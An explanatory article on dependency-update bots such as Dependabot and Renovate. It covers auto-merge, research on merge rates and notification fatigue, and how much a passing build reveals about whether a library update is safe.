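# Dependency-update bots and auto-merge as a precedent for AI agents that commit code

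## What is a dependency-update bot, and how does its change get merged without a person?

A dependency-update bot is a program that watches for new releases of the libraries a software project uses and proposes changes to adopt them. It follows fixed rules, and its typical change only raises a version number. The most relevant bots here are Dependabot, which is part of the code-hosting service GitHub, and Renovate, which works on GitHub and several competing hosts. Many projects pair the bot with auto-merge, which accepts a change without a person reviewing the decision as soon as the change meets conditions that someone set beforehand. The usual condition is a green build, meaning a run of the project's automated build and tests in which every check passed.

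### A small project and its dependencies

In July 2019 a developer with the username magarcia updated one package used by a personal blog from version 0.2.1 to 0.2.7. GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* records this update as the millionth change from Dependabot that projects had accepted. The blog is a convenient example because it is so simple.

The blog runs on Gatsby, a JavaScript tool for building websites, and its build uses a package called babel-preset-gatsby that other people write and publish. A package that a project relies on is called a dependency. JavaScript projects list the packages they use directly in a manifest, a file named package.json. Those packages have their own dependencies, which can have more in turn, and the manifest lists none of these. A second file, the lockfile, does. As Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues explain in *Investigating the Resolution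 of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*, it stores the exact tree of direct and indirect dependencies, with a hash of each package's contents and its location in the registry. The registry is the public server from which developers download packages, which for JavaScript is npm. A manifest often allows a range of versions, so without a lockfile, two people who install the project a month apart can run different code.

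Version numbers give some information about what changed. Microsoft's *Dependabot security updates* says that Dependabot checks semantic versioning, in which a number has the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. A publisher raises the major number for a change that can break projects using the package, the minor number for new features and the patch number for fixes. This depends on publishers following the convention, and Renovate's documentation warns that a package below version 1.0.0 may make breaking changes at any time. The blog's move from 0.2.1 to 0.2.7 therefore looks like a harmless patch, but it could contain a breaking change even if the publisher followed the convention.

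The blog's code sits in a repository on GitHub. A proposed change normally starts on a branch, which is a parallel line of the code. It reaches the main branch through a pull request, a page that shows which lines differ and lets a maintainer merge them. Opening a pull request can also start an automated build, often through GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows. Each test run produces a check that passes or fails. A failed check doesn't block the merge unless someone has made that check required. GitHub's documentation advises projects that test Dependabot's pull requests to require those checks on the target branch, so that GitHub blocks the merge until they pass.

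### The bot's cycle

A maintainer sets up Dependabot to check for new releases by adding a short configuration file to the repository that specifies the package manager, the directory containing the manifest and how often to check. At each interval, according to GitHub's *About version updates for dependencies*, Dependabot checks the manifests on the repository's default branch for outdated dependencies. It has to look up the available versions in the registry and compare them with the project's.

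The bot then picks a version, which for an ordinary update is the latest one, according to GitHub. Maintainers can restrict the choice. An example in Renovate's *Configuration Options* keeps the Angular framework at version 1.5 or below, even if the registry offers a newer one. By default, Dependabot now also waits at least three days after a release before proposing it, as GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains.

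Next comes the edit. If the blog's manifest names exact versions, the change to that file is one line out and one line in:

```diff
-    "babel-preset-gatsby": "0.2.1",
+    "babel-preset-gatsby": "0.2.7",
```

The lockfile has to change with it, to record the new version and hash. That part of the diff can be much longer, because the new release may bring different dependencies of its own. Renovate can also refresh the lockfile alone, installing the newest versions that the manifest's ranges already allow. Renovate's maintainers think this is probably the lowest-risk update to merge automatically.

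The bot then opens a pull request. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), a study of Dependabot on GitHub, notes that the pull request's text names the dependency, its current version and its updated version. A typical example from September 2025, archived on ecosyste.ms, has the old and new version numbers in the title, labels that mark it as a dependency change, and release notes copied from the package's release page. The security pull requests that Mohayeji and colleagues studied also included a compatibility score, which is the percentage of successful test runs in other public repositories that had received the same update.

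In GitHub's documentation, the next step is for a person to check that the tests pass, read the changelog and release notes, and merge. The bot finds the release and does the clerical work, saving a few minutes per update by GitHub's estimate. Up to this point, only the compatibility score bears on whether the library's new code works in this project. The project's tests and the person's reading of the notes have to show whether it does, and auto-merge leaves only the tests.

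Pull requests can also become outdated while they wait. If a bot opens two pull requests that update different packages but change the same lockfile, merging one may leave the other in conflict with the main branch. According to Renovate's documentation, the bot then rebases the remaining branch, reapplying its update on top of the current main branch, and this starts a new round of tests. Dependabot also rebases by default to resolve conflicts, though yeikel complained to GitHub in *Document how and when Dependabot triggers auto rebase* that it sometimes does so promptly and sometimes not.

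A newer release may come out while a bot's pull request is still open. Mohayeji and colleagues describe how the original version of Dependabot commonly replaced an open security pull request with a new one when this happened. They also cite an earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues, which found that Dependabot itself had closed most of the security pull requests that were never merged. A closed pull request from a bot is therefore weak evidence that a maintainer reviewed and rejected the update.

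### Version updates and security updates

Dependabot proposes a version update because a newer release exists, and a security update because the release the project already uses has a known vulnerability. GitHub maintains a database of advisories, each listing a package's affected and patched releases. When the database or the project's dependency files change, Dependabot scans the project's dependencies and raises an alert for any vulnerable version. If the maintainers have enabled security updates, it also opens a pull request. According to GitHub, an advisory always triggers these pull requests, regardless of the schedule in the configuration file.

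Version updates and security updates also propose different versions. Suppose a project uses version 2.3.0 of a library, a vulnerability was fixed in 2.3.4, and the latest release is 3.1.0. A version update would propose 3.1.0, a new major version that may break the project's code. A security update would propose 2.3.4, the minimum version without the vulnerability. The original Dependabot instead proposed the latest non-vulnerable release for security updates.

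Outsiders can't reliably tell security updates from version updates. GitHub shows the security notice on a pull request only to people with the right access, and *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* reports that Dependabot, for security reasons, stopped labelling security updates. This makes the research harder to interpret. Mohayeji and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting their data to June 2019 through May 2020, when GitHub's built-in Dependabot offered security updates but not yet version updates.

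### Greenkeeper, Dependabot and Renovate

Dependabot had its first pull request merged in April 2017 and its millionth a little over two years later. Some projects used more than one update bot. Mohayeji and colleagues excluded 390 projects for this reason from a set of 1,492 JavaScript projects that had received at least one Dependabot security update. The bots they give as examples include Greenkeeper, Renovate and the original Dependabot. Greenkeeper, which served JavaScript projects, closed in 2020.

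Dependabot's team joined GitHub in May 2019, and for about two years there were two versions of Dependabot. The original, renamed Dependabot Preview, remained an app that users installed separately. GitHub built the new version into its platform, adding security updates in June 2019 and version updates in June 2020. GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* announced that the original would shut down on 3 August 2021 and reported that more than seven million of its pull requests had been merged across more than 30,000 organisations. Dependabot is now a standard feature of GitHub and runs on GitHub Actions, even in repositories whose owners have otherwise turned Actions off.

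Renovate remains the main alternative to Dependabot. According to its current documentation, it works on GitHub, GitLab, Azure, Bitbucket and other hosts, and supports more than a hundred package managers and file formats. The company Mend offers it as an app. Most relevant here, Renovate has built-in auto-merge, which Dependabot has lacked since 2021.

### Bots that merge their own pull requests

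Dependabot Preview could merge its own pull requests. *Automatic Dependabot merges* (2022), a developer's blog post, describes how a user ticked one checkbox and the bot then merged each open pull request as soon as the tests passed. Users could also enable auto-merge in a configuration file. In 2020, the Stack Overflow user andyandy posted one from a Python project, with an auto-merge rule that matched every type of dependency and update, including major version updates.

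Renovate leaves auto-merge off unless a maintainer enables it, either for all updates or for chosen packages and kinds of update. Normally, Renovate opens a pull request, then merges it on a later run if the checks have passed and the branch is up to date with the main branch. This can be slow. Renovate merges only one branch per run into each target branch, since each merge may change or cancel the remaining updates. According to its documentation, users should allow about two hours before troubleshooting. If Renovate runs hourly and people commit every fifteen minutes, the merge can be delayed repeatedly because the branch is out of date again at each run. By default, Renovate therefore uses the code host's own auto-merge for the final step where one exists.

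Renovate's maintainers recommend auto-merge for any update the user would have merged anyway, and advise against it when the user would want to read the changelog or the code first. That makes sense for an update like a patch to a code formatter, which a maintainer might approve unread, because requiring a click then does little except delay it.

### Why GitHub left auto-merge out

GitHub, by contrast, left auto-merge out when it rebuilt Dependabot. In its farewell to Dependabot Preview, it said the feature would not carry over "for the foreseeable future" because users should always verify dependencies before merging them. Users looking for the missing setting shared a fuller statement, which is reproduced in an answer in andyandy's thread and in *No Auto Merge* (2021), a user's page from that January. In it, GitHub was concerned that auto-merge could be used to "quickly propagate a malicious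 package across the ecosystem".

This argument is about how quickly a malicious release can spread across thousands of projects, and it has little to do with how well any one project tests. Such a release can pass every test. If every project that uses the package merges it within the hour, the attacker's code is in all of them before anyone has looked at it. Requiring a person to approve each merge slows the spread, even if that person is careless, because people sleep and take weekends off. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone verifies the update, since a maintainer can click through a dozen of them on Monday morning without checking any.

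GitHub's farewell post also suggested that users who had vetted their dependencies, or who only used internal ones, could still merge updates automatically by adding a third-party merge app or writing a workflow. Many did. koj-co says it made *Dependabot Pull Request Action*, which labels, approves and merges Dependabot's pull requests, because the old feature was removed. Mergify's *Replacing Dependabot Preview auto-merge feature* advertised a commercial merge app as the substitute, with sample rules that merge updates when the tests pass and skip major versions by comparing the version numbers in the pull request's title. Britain's GOV.UK runs a central service, *govuk-dependabot-merger*, which approves and merges selected updates once a day, except on weekends and bank holidays, for repositories that have opted in.

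Turning on auto-merge used to take a second with a checkbox, whereas *Automatic Dependabot merges* reports several days of copying from blog posts and fixing syntax. Each project is also now responsible for its own merge conditions, which it writes or copies from someone else. These changes probably reduced the number of projects with auto-merge, although setup has become easier since GitHub's documentation began providing a recipe in 2021.

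### Switching on the host's auto-merge from a workflow

Anyone with the necessary rights can mark a pull request for auto-merge, and GitHub then merges it once it has passed the tests and received the approvals that the branch's rules require. In GitHub's recipe, a workflow marks the pull request. The workflow starts when a pull request opens, confirms that the author is Dependabot, and fetches structured data about the update: the dependency's name, whether the project uses it in production or only in development, and whether the change is major, minor or patch. If the update fits the maintainer's rule (in GitHub's sample, a patch update to one named package), the workflow runs a single command that turns on auto-merge. It needs permission to write to the repository to do this.

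The workflow doesn't check the test results itself. It relies on GitHub to hold the pull request back, and GitHub does so only for required checks. A commenter in andyandy's thread found in 2021 that without required checks, the command merged the pull request immediately. Renovate can also use GitHub's auto-merge, and its documentation carries a similar warning that if a project turns on the rule for required checks but selects none, GitHub might merge updates with failing tests. An older workflow in andyandy's thread didn't use auto-merge. It approved the pull request and then merged it without waiting for anything. The Ruby project's workflow waits for the language's main test jobs before it moves on to merging.

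Some projects also require an approving review, which automation can supply. *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, another developer's write-up, gives a workflow that approves each Dependabot pull request and then turns on auto-merge for minor and patch updates. GitHub's documentation has a sample workflow for automatic approval, and Mend's Renovate app has companion apps that only approve pull requests. A pull request can therefore be approved without anyone having read it. To guard against one kind of abuse, GitHub has since March 2021 turned auto-merge off if someone without write access pushes new changes to the pull request after a maintainer has enabled it, according to its *Updated pull request auto-merge behavior for users without write access* (2021).

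Until recently, a maintainer, or a script acting for one, could also have Dependabot merge a pull request by commenting "@dependabot merge" on it. This worked less well after Dependabot was built into GitHub. A project could give the old app's account the right to push to a protected branch, but the built-in bot has no such account, and zebraflesh reported in *GitHub-native Dependabot can't merge to protect branch* that the command failed for that reason. On 27 January 2026 GitHub retired the command, along with those for squashing and merging, cancelling a merge, closing and reopening. Its advance notice gave less confusion and better reliability as the reasons. GitHub now directs users to the ordinary merge controls on its website, on the command line and in its API. *Dependabot PR Comment Commands* (2026) still lists commands that concern the update itself, such as rebasing a pull request,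 recreating it from scratch and ignoring a dependency from then on.

### Pushing straight to the branch

Renovate can also merge an update without a pull request. The bot creates a branch, waits for the test results, and rebases the branch whenever the main branch gets new commits. If the branch is up to date and every test passes, Renovate pushes the commit directly to the main branch. It opens a pull request only if tests fail or are still pending after a set time, 25 hours by default. This mode does not work in projects that require pull requests, because the bot must be able to push directly to the main branch.

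Renovate's maintainers recommend that users consider merging updates without a pull request, because even an automatically merged pull request sends one notification when it opens and another when it closes. To reduce notifications further, Renovate by default assigns reviewers to a pull request set to merge automatically only if the tests fail.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what steps separate the main branch from the software's users. When a team at GitLab enabled Renovate's auto-merge for runwayctl, an internal tool, it justified the decision by saying that no update could reach production directly. Projects that use the tool would first have to update their own version of it, and a test project would get the change first. A project that deploys its main branch automatically lacks this protection. If it also allows direct pushes, a new library release can reach its users with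 only a line in the commit history as a record.

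## How do maintainers handle the number of updates?

Much of auto-merge's appeal comes from the number of updates. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* covers 1,823 popular, active projects on GitHub. By February 2022, the median project had received 204 pull requests from Dependabot, roughly two a week, compared with about four commits a week. Some projects had received thousands. Many of these pull requests updated tools that projects use only during development. The five packages with the most pull requests, including the code checker ESLint and the bundler webpack, are all mainly used this way and account for about one in seven pull requests.

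### More upgrades, and more reversals

The bots seem to get projects to update. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects: 2,578 had received pull requests from the bot Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge (an image on the project's page that turns red when its dependencies are out of date), and 1,273 had neither. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as the projects with neither. The projects with badges upgraded 1.4 times as often, although a badge doesn't open pull requests. So a large part of the bot's effect may come from telling people that a new release exists. Maintainers who installed either tool may also have cared more about updating to begin with.

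*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* measured technical lag, meaning how much older a project's dependencies are, on average, than their latest releases, in 613 JavaScript projects. The mean lag fell from 49 days when the projects adopted Dependabot to 25 days three months later, but in about a third of the projects it was already falling before adoption. A regression that allows for the existing trend still shows a drop of about 31 days at adoption, so Dependabot probably helped. However, the study doesn't adjust for other differences between projects.

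Projects that updated faster also reversed more updates. Mirhosseini and Parnin counted 22,063 downgrades and 136,459 upgrades in the Greenkeeper projects, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades. These projects downgraded 35% more than the projects with neither tool, usually two or three days after the upgrade. Developers probably merged updates quickly and then found that their code no longer worked.

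### Merge rates from 25% to 76%

Maintainers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Most later studies found higher merge rates for Dependabot. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) reported that JavaScript projects merged about two thirds of Dependabot's security updates. *Dependabot and security pull requests* (Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha, 2024) used a much larger sample and reported that only a quarter were merged.

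| Study | Pull requests counted | Period | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper, JavaScript projects | Published 2017 | 32% with an automated build, 27% without |
| Alfadel and colleagues | 13,003 Dependabot security updates, excluding open ones, in 2,904 projects | June 2017 to April 2020 | 65% |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | 4,195 Dependabot security updates, excluding open ones, in 978 projects | June 2019 to May 2020 | 57% |
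| *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* | 502,752 ordinary Dependabot updates in 1,823 projects | 2020 to February 2022 | 70% |
| *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* | 37,313 Dependabot security updates in the same projects | 2020 to February 2022 | 74% to 76% |
| Rebatchi and colleagues | 401,236 Dependabot security updates, including open ones, in 47,154 repositories | May 2017 to September 2023 | 25% |

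These rates differ largely because the studies counted different pull requests. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* included only projects that had merged at least ten of Dependabot's pull requests, which leaves out anyone who turned the bot on and ignored it. Rebatchi and colleagues collected more obscure repositories, with a median of one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and 31% of the pull requests they studied were still open. They also searched for pull requests with a "security" label, which Dependabot has since stopped applying. So their sample probably leans toward the old Dependabot Preview, which often replaced its own pull requests.

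Rebatchi and colleagues found that developers themselves rejected only 8% of the pull requests that were closed without a merge, or about 14,000. Developers merged 71,131 by hand, so they accepted about 83% of the pull requests they decided on themselves. The merge rate was still only 25% because most of the other pull requests either stayed open or were closed by the bot.

The same study found large differences between bots. Projects merged 56% of Renovate's security pull requests but only 6% of those from Snyk, a security company's bot, and left 85% of Snyk's open. They merged 74% of the security pull requests that people wrote. However, *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* found similar merge proportions for five bots across 93 projects, so the kind of project that installs each bot may matter more than the bot.

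Alfadel and colleagues read the discussion on 4,440 closed pull requests to find out why some security updates stay unmerged. In 51% of cases a newer pull request had superseded the old one, and in 30% someone had already made the update by hand. Another 7% were for a dependency the project had since removed, and 6% conflicted with another package's version requirement. Maintainers closed only 3% because tests failed. That figure probably understates how often updates broke something, since a failing pull request that sits untouched until the next release counts as superseded.

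A further 1% broke a project rule, such as one requiring contributors to sign a licence agreement. The box-ui-elements project had this rule and closed Dependabot's pull requests, but a maintainer then made the same change in 8 of the 15 cases the researchers checked.

An unmerged pull request can still lead to a fix, although more slowly. Mohayeji and colleagues followed 4,978 vulnerabilities for which Dependabot had proposed a fix. Projects fixed 53% by merging the bot's change and 30% by hand, and hadn't fixed 16%. Manual fixes often took up to several months.

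### From too many notifications to merging unread

Mirhosseini and Parnin use the term "notification fatigue" for when a bot sends so many pull requests that developers get annoyed and start to ignore them all. Passing tests didn't prevent this. Where Greenkeeper's pull requests triggered an automated build, 76% of the builds passed, but maintainers merged only 32% of the pull requests, so more than half of the updates that passed were not merged.

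Maintainers can also cope by merging every update that passes the tests. In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, maintainers who merged an ordinary update did so after a median of about four hours. Of the 131 developers who answered its survey, 85% said they responded quickly to an update if they could merge it safely. Developers usually judge safety by the tests, and they often had little other information because a quarter of the pull requests had no release notes.

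One respondent reported merging about 60 dependencies a day. Reading the notes for all of them would take five hours at five minutes each. The same person pointed out that they couldn't know whether hackers had published one of those versions. Another respondent said that auto-merge "basically already happens when I merge such PRs". A maintainer who already merges this way gives up very little review by turning on auto-merge.

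*Painless Dependency Upgrades with Renovate App*, a developer's blog post, reports that 9 of the 15 closed pull requests in one fairly small project were dependency updates, most of them routine. The developer began to wonder why Greenkeeper couldn't merge a patch update from a trusted library when the project's own tests were good and had passed. In *renovate*, an interview with SurviveJS, Renovate's author Rhys Arkins also presented auto-merge as a way to reduce human work.

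None of these studies observed whether anyone read the updates before merging them, so the evidence that fatigue leads to unread approval comes only from what developers say. In the survey, more respondents disagreed (47%) than agreed (31%) that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle. Respondents pointed out that updates are much easier to handle in a small Ruby project than in a large JavaScript one.

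Mohayeji and colleagues found modest signs of overload. Projects that received three or four security updates fixed 91% of the vulnerabilities, while projects with eleven or more fixed 84%. But projects with only one or two updates fixed the smallest share, 76%, so the number of updates can't fully explain the differences. The share of fixes made by merging the bot's change rose with the number of updates, from 53% to 71%.

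Overload would matter less if maintainers reliably picked out the urgent updates, but studies differ on whether they do. Alfadel and colleagues found that the severity of a vulnerability made no significant difference to whether a project merged the fix within four days. Mohayeji and colleagues, who followed each vulnerability until someone fixed it, found that critical ones got attention sooner. Their method also counts fixes made by hand, so it is better evidence of what maintainers prioritised.

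Auto-merge was already fairly common in the years these studies cover. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* reports that third-party apps and workflows merged 8.17% of pull requests. Rebatchi and colleagues report that 30% of merged pull requests were merged automatically, which is 7.6% of all the pull requests in their data.

Dependabot merged 78% of those updates within minutes, whereas the median merge by hand took two days. Alfadel and colleagues recommended auto-merge for security updates, especially in projects that nobody is actively developing, because half of the unmerged pull requests had been superseded while waiting. This is a good argument against delay, but in an inactive project nobody may notice for weeks that an update has broken something.

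Cutting the number of notifications helps only if the remaining ones are worth reading. Greenkeeper opened a GitHub issue when a new release of a dependency, within the version range a project already allowed, made the project's tests fail. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied the overhead this created. According to the summary in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, the issues took a lot of maintenance work, and many were false alarms caused by problems in the project's own build. A maintainer had to investigate each issue to find out whether it was a false alarm.

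### Schedules and limits

The simplest response is to have the bot check less often. Some publishers release several versions in a row while they fix small mistakes. Mirhosseini and Parnin give the example of request, a JavaScript package for making web requests, which went through several versions within minutes. One commit message read "oops. forgot to remove debug", and the next change removed a trailing comma. A bot that reacts to every release can open a pull request for each version, while one that checks on Monday mornings proposes only the last, so nobody has to test or read about the others.

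Dependabot also limits how many of its version-update pull requests can be open at once, with a default of five. Unlike a schedule, this limit makes a sixth update wait until one of the first five is merged or closed. If five updates fail their tests and nobody deals with them, they can block all the others, including some that would have passed.

Projects tend to start with settings that allow many updates. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* examined 3,921 Dependabot configurations in 1,588 projects and found that 56.2% checked for updates daily and only 7% monthly. More than a third raised the limit on open pull requests above the default of five, and 87% let the bot update every dependency.

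Later changes tended to reduce the bot's activity. About 43% of the projects had edited these settings at some point, and 336 had made the checks less frequent. Among changes to the pull request limit made more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. One developer reduced it to a single pull request. Daily checks are therefore the most common setting partly because people chose them before they had experience with the bot.

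### Grouped updates

A grouped update raises several dependencies in one pull request. It was the most requested feature in the survey, named by 29 of the 84 respondents whose answers the researchers could categorise, ahead of auto-merge with 19. Some developers were already grouping by hand. They let Dependabot tell them what was outdated, then updated everything at once with the ordinary package manager. Renovate already supported grouping at the time, and Dependabot has since added it. A Dependabot configuration can combine all three measures:

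```yaml
version: 2
updates:
  - package-ecosystem: "npm"
    directory: "/"
    schedule:
      interval: "weekly"
    open-pull-requests-limit: 5
    groups:
      lint-tools:
        patterns:
          - "eslint*"
          - "@typescript-eslint/*"
      small-updates:
        update-types:
          - "minor"
          - "patch"
```

The first group selects packages by name, so ESLint and its TypeScript companions are updated together. The second collects minor and patch updates to all other packages. A major update to any of those other packages still gets its own pull request, which makes sense because a maintainer is most likely to want to read it.

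Grouping updates by name also helps with libraries that work only in matching versions. Alfadel and colleagues describe eslint-config-airbnb, a set of ESLint rules that works only with certain versions of ESLint. If a bot proposes the two updates separately, each can fail even though the two together would pass. Maintainers who can't group such packages have to combine the changes themselves. Of the 27 projects that explained why they had dropped Dependabot, seven mentioned the lack of grouping.

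Grouping unrelated packages is riskier. Suppose each update has a 3% chance of breaking the build, independently of the others. A group of five would then pass 86% of the time (0.97^5), but a group of 20 would pass only 54% of the time (0.97^20). The larger group would be blocked nearly half the time, and a single bad update could hold up 19 good ones.

If exactly one of the 20 updates is bad, the maintainer can find it by repeatedly halving the group. The maintainer first tests ten updates. If that build fails, the bad update is among them, and if it passes, the bad update is in the other ten. Finding it this way takes at most five runs. One more run confirms that the remaining 19 work together, for a total of up to seven, including the original failure. About a quarter of failing groups would contain more than one bad update, and the search would have to start again, but the average is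 still fewer than five runs per group.

Twenty separate pull requests need at least 20 runs, and often many more, because each merge can force the bot to rebase and retest the rest. If all 20 are open at once, the worst case is 20 runs, then 19, then 18, and so on, totaling 210. Dependabot's default limit of five open pull requests reduces this to 90. A bot that rebases only the pull request it is about to merge needs 39. Three projects stopped using Dependabot because of such build costs, and maintainers complained that its constant rebasing used up their paid build time.

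Grouping updates into one pull request saves a great deal of computing, but when a group fails, somebody has to find the update responsible, which separate pull requests would show immediately. None of the bots' usual settings automate that search. Grouping also doesn't reduce the amount of changelog text to read, and it probably makes people even less likely to read it.

The result depends heavily on the 3%, which is only an illustration. At the 24% failure rate that Mirhosseini and Parnin found for Greenkeeper, a group of 20 would pass less than once in 200 attempts, and a group of five about a quarter of the time. A project can estimate its own rate from its past updates. Where patch updates almost never fail, large groups of them will usually pass. Major updates fail more often in most projects and are better updated individually or grouped only with packages that have to be updated at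 the same time.

### Switching the bots off

One developer surveyed by Mirhosseini and Parnin argued that updating is usually more trouble than it's worth, so the best strategy is to do it infrequently. Another said that update tools create an artificial sense of urgency in less experienced engineers, who end up constantly responding to dependency changes when they could be building something of value.

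*Continuous Deployments on Non Essential Projects*, another developer's blog post, describes an extreme case: a demonstration project with about 1,500 commits, 99% of which the developer guessed were updates from Renovate. The project wasn't in production, and the developer hadn't worked on it for years but had planned to keep it current until they returned to it. The updates also made it harder to find a specific change in the history.

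Projects also update packages they don't use. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies* (2021) found that 22.6% of the Dependabot updates that developers accepted were to direct dependencies the project never used. The rate for updates that developers made themselves was almost the same, at 22.0%. Dependabot and developers together made 6,091 unnecessary updates in 143 projects, which brought in 1,883 more unused indirect dependencies. Removing the unused packages would end all of these updates, while switching off the bot would save only the time spent on its share.

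A more moderate proposal is to turn off version updates and keep only warnings about vulnerabilities that can affect the project. Several developers in the *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* survey wanted something like this. One asked for Dependabot to ignore vulnerabilities in development tools that never run in production. A stricter filter would trace which functions the project's code can call and report only vulnerabilities in those functions. If a library has a flaw in its XML parser and the project uses only the library's date functions, the maintainer gets no alert. This could remove a lot of alerts, but it needs advisories that name the affected functions, and the tracing is less reliable in languages like JavaScript, where a program can decide at run time which function to call.

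The usual reply is that postponed updates get bigger. The company behind the npm registry made this argument when it introduced Greenkeeper to its business customers, warning that upgrades become more difficult and risky the further a project drifts from the latest release. The company was promoting a product, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a project is still on version 1 of a library when a serious vulnerability is fixed only in version 3, its developers have to work through two sets of breaking changes in a hurry. If something then fails, far more changes could have caused it.

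Waiting can also save work. A project that skips version 2 doesn't have to adopt features that version 3 removes or deal with bugs that version 3 fixes. The studies here count merges and days, but none compares the total hours spent on updates by projects that update constantly and projects that update once a year.

Rebatchi and colleagues classified about 13,800 security updates by size and found that 60% were patch updates and only 5% were major ones. This suggests that most projects could turn off routine updates for a while and still apply security fixes easily. But all the projects studied used Dependabot, and many probably had fairly current dependencies. Major updates would likely make up a larger share of security fixes in a project that had ignored its dependencies for several years.

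Projects can also turn off a bot and still keep up with updates. Of the 206 projects that dropped Dependabot in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, 68% moved to another bot or wrote their own automation, most often choosing Renovate. Others can schedule regular reviews. One developer described to Mirhosseini and Parnin a practice of reviewing dependencies every quarter and then recommending upgrades to management. With this schedule, updates wait no more than about three months for review, and someone has a reason to read what has changed.

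## What does a passing build show about an update?

Developers who merge updates quickly mostly rely on their tests to show which are safe. When a bot raises a library's version number, the project's own code stays the same, and tests written for that code run against new library code. If they pass, the new version works in the places where the tests use it and check the result, but the tests may never run the library code that changed.

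A breaking update is a new library version that makes a project fail to build or behave wrongly. If it passes every check anyway, this is a false pass, and a project with auto-merge will merge the update.

### What the build can catch

In a compiled language such as Java, the compiler checks that everything the project uses from a library still exists in a compatible form. If a release drops a function that the project calls, the build fails even if the project has no tests. Adding to a library can also break the build. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of JavaServlet, a library for web applications. Version 3.1.0 added a method to an interface, a list of methods that certain classes must provide. A class in the Spring TestContext Framework was based on that interface but lacked the new method, so it no longer compiled.

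The Java compiler checks only the project's own code. Indirect dependencies arrive already compiled, and Java usually looks for each function they call when the program first uses it. If one library has dropped a function that another still calls, the error may therefore appear only while the program is running. In JavaScript and Python, even a call in the project's own code to a missing function fails only when the program reaches that line, so the build catches it only if a test runs that line.

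Changes in behaviour are harder to catch. If an update changes how a function rounds prices, the code still compiles and runs. The build fails only if a test calls the function, directly or indirectly, with an input that the old and new versions round differently, and then checks something that depends on the result.

Tests often replace outside services with stand-ins, which hides some changes completely. Suppose a shop's checkout function calls a payment library and treats the reply "ok" as a successful payment. To avoid charging a real card, the test uses a fake version of the library:

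```python
class FakeGateway:
    def charge(self, amount):
        return "ok"

def test_checkout():
    assert checkout(["book"], FakeGateway()) == "paid"
```

If a new release of the payment library returns "succeeded" instead of "ok", this test still passes because the fake still returns "ok". The shop would then reject every real payment.

Many pull requests don't get even this much testing. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, collected 579,206 Dependabot pull requests from 7,733 projects and found automated checks on only 38% of them. The figure was 71% in the popular, active projects covered by *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*. Rombaut and colleagues also classed 11% of the checks as useless for judging whether an update works, such as a check that adds a label to the pull request, and another 7% only examined code style.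 About 1% of the pull requests in this analysis had only useless checks, and 94% of those passed.

### Planting faults in libraries

Hejderup and Gousios (2022), in *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, measured how much of this a typical test suite catches. They started with 1,823 Java projects on GitHub that displayed a badge from a testing or code-quality service, and could run their measurements on 521 of them. These projects probably have better tests than most.

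The researchers first measured coverage by listing the library functions that each project's code could call, then running its tests and recording which of these functions they executed. In the median project, the tests covered 58% of calls to direct dependencies and 21% of calls to direct and indirect dependencies combined. In 67 projects, the tests covered less than 10% of direct calls. The lists include some calls that never happen in practice, so true coverage may be somewhat higher.

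The second measurement used mutation testing, which means making small deliberate errors in code to see whether the tests fail. Developers normally do this to their own code, but Hejderup and Gousios did it to the libraries. They changed a plus to a minus, "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", or "and" to "or", and treated each altered library as an artificial update. They made 1,122,420 of these updates for the 262 projects that worked with their tools.

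On average, a project's tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. A quarter of the projects caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies, but only about an eighth did so for indirect ones.

The 47% catch rate covers only faults that the researchers planted in functions the tests had executed. Tests can run a faulty line and still pass. For example, a test that never uses zero can't distinguish "greater than zero" from "greater than or equal to zero". Faults in functions that the tests never call would all go unnoticed, so the catch rate over all of a project's library calls must be lower than 47%. Multiplying 47% by 55%, the mean coverage of direct calls, gives about 26%. This is only a rough estimate, since the two averages come from different sets of projects. The true figure could be higher if projects with high coverage also check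 results more carefully.

Hejderup and Gousios acknowledge that planted faults are no substitute for the changes in actual releases. Removing a function, a common kind of breaking change, would often stop the code from compiling, so tests and the compiler together probably catch more than 47% of such changes. But a library's own tests would catch many flipped operators before publication. The faults that reach users have already passed one set of tests, and some are changes that the library's developers made on purpose.

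The researchers therefore also examined 22 real pull requests that Dependabot opened in April 2020. They compared the old and new library code, traced how the project used it, and judged whether the update could change the project's behaviour unexpectedly. This took one to four hours per pull request, far longer than most maintainers would spend on a routine update.

They judged 15 of the updates safe and four unsafe. The other three updated libraries that the projects declared but never used, so a passing build gave no evidence about those libraries. The tests passed on three of the four unsafe updates and failed on one safe update. In total, 20 builds passed, three of them for unsafe updates.

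The sample is small, and the researchers left out updates to build plugins and testing tools, which made up many of Dependabot's pull requests. Maintainers confirmed only one of the cases the researchers judged unsafe. It involved Apache's commons-lang3, a widely used library with a good reputation. The library had changed how it calculates the similarity of two pieces of text, so its reputation was not a good reason to skip testing it.

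### Tracing the changed code

Hejderup and Gousios also built a tool, Uppdatera, that looks for risky updates without running tests. It compares the old and new versions of a library to find changed functions, then traces which functions the project's code can call. If the project can reach a changed function, Uppdatera marks the update as potentially unsafe and shows the call path.

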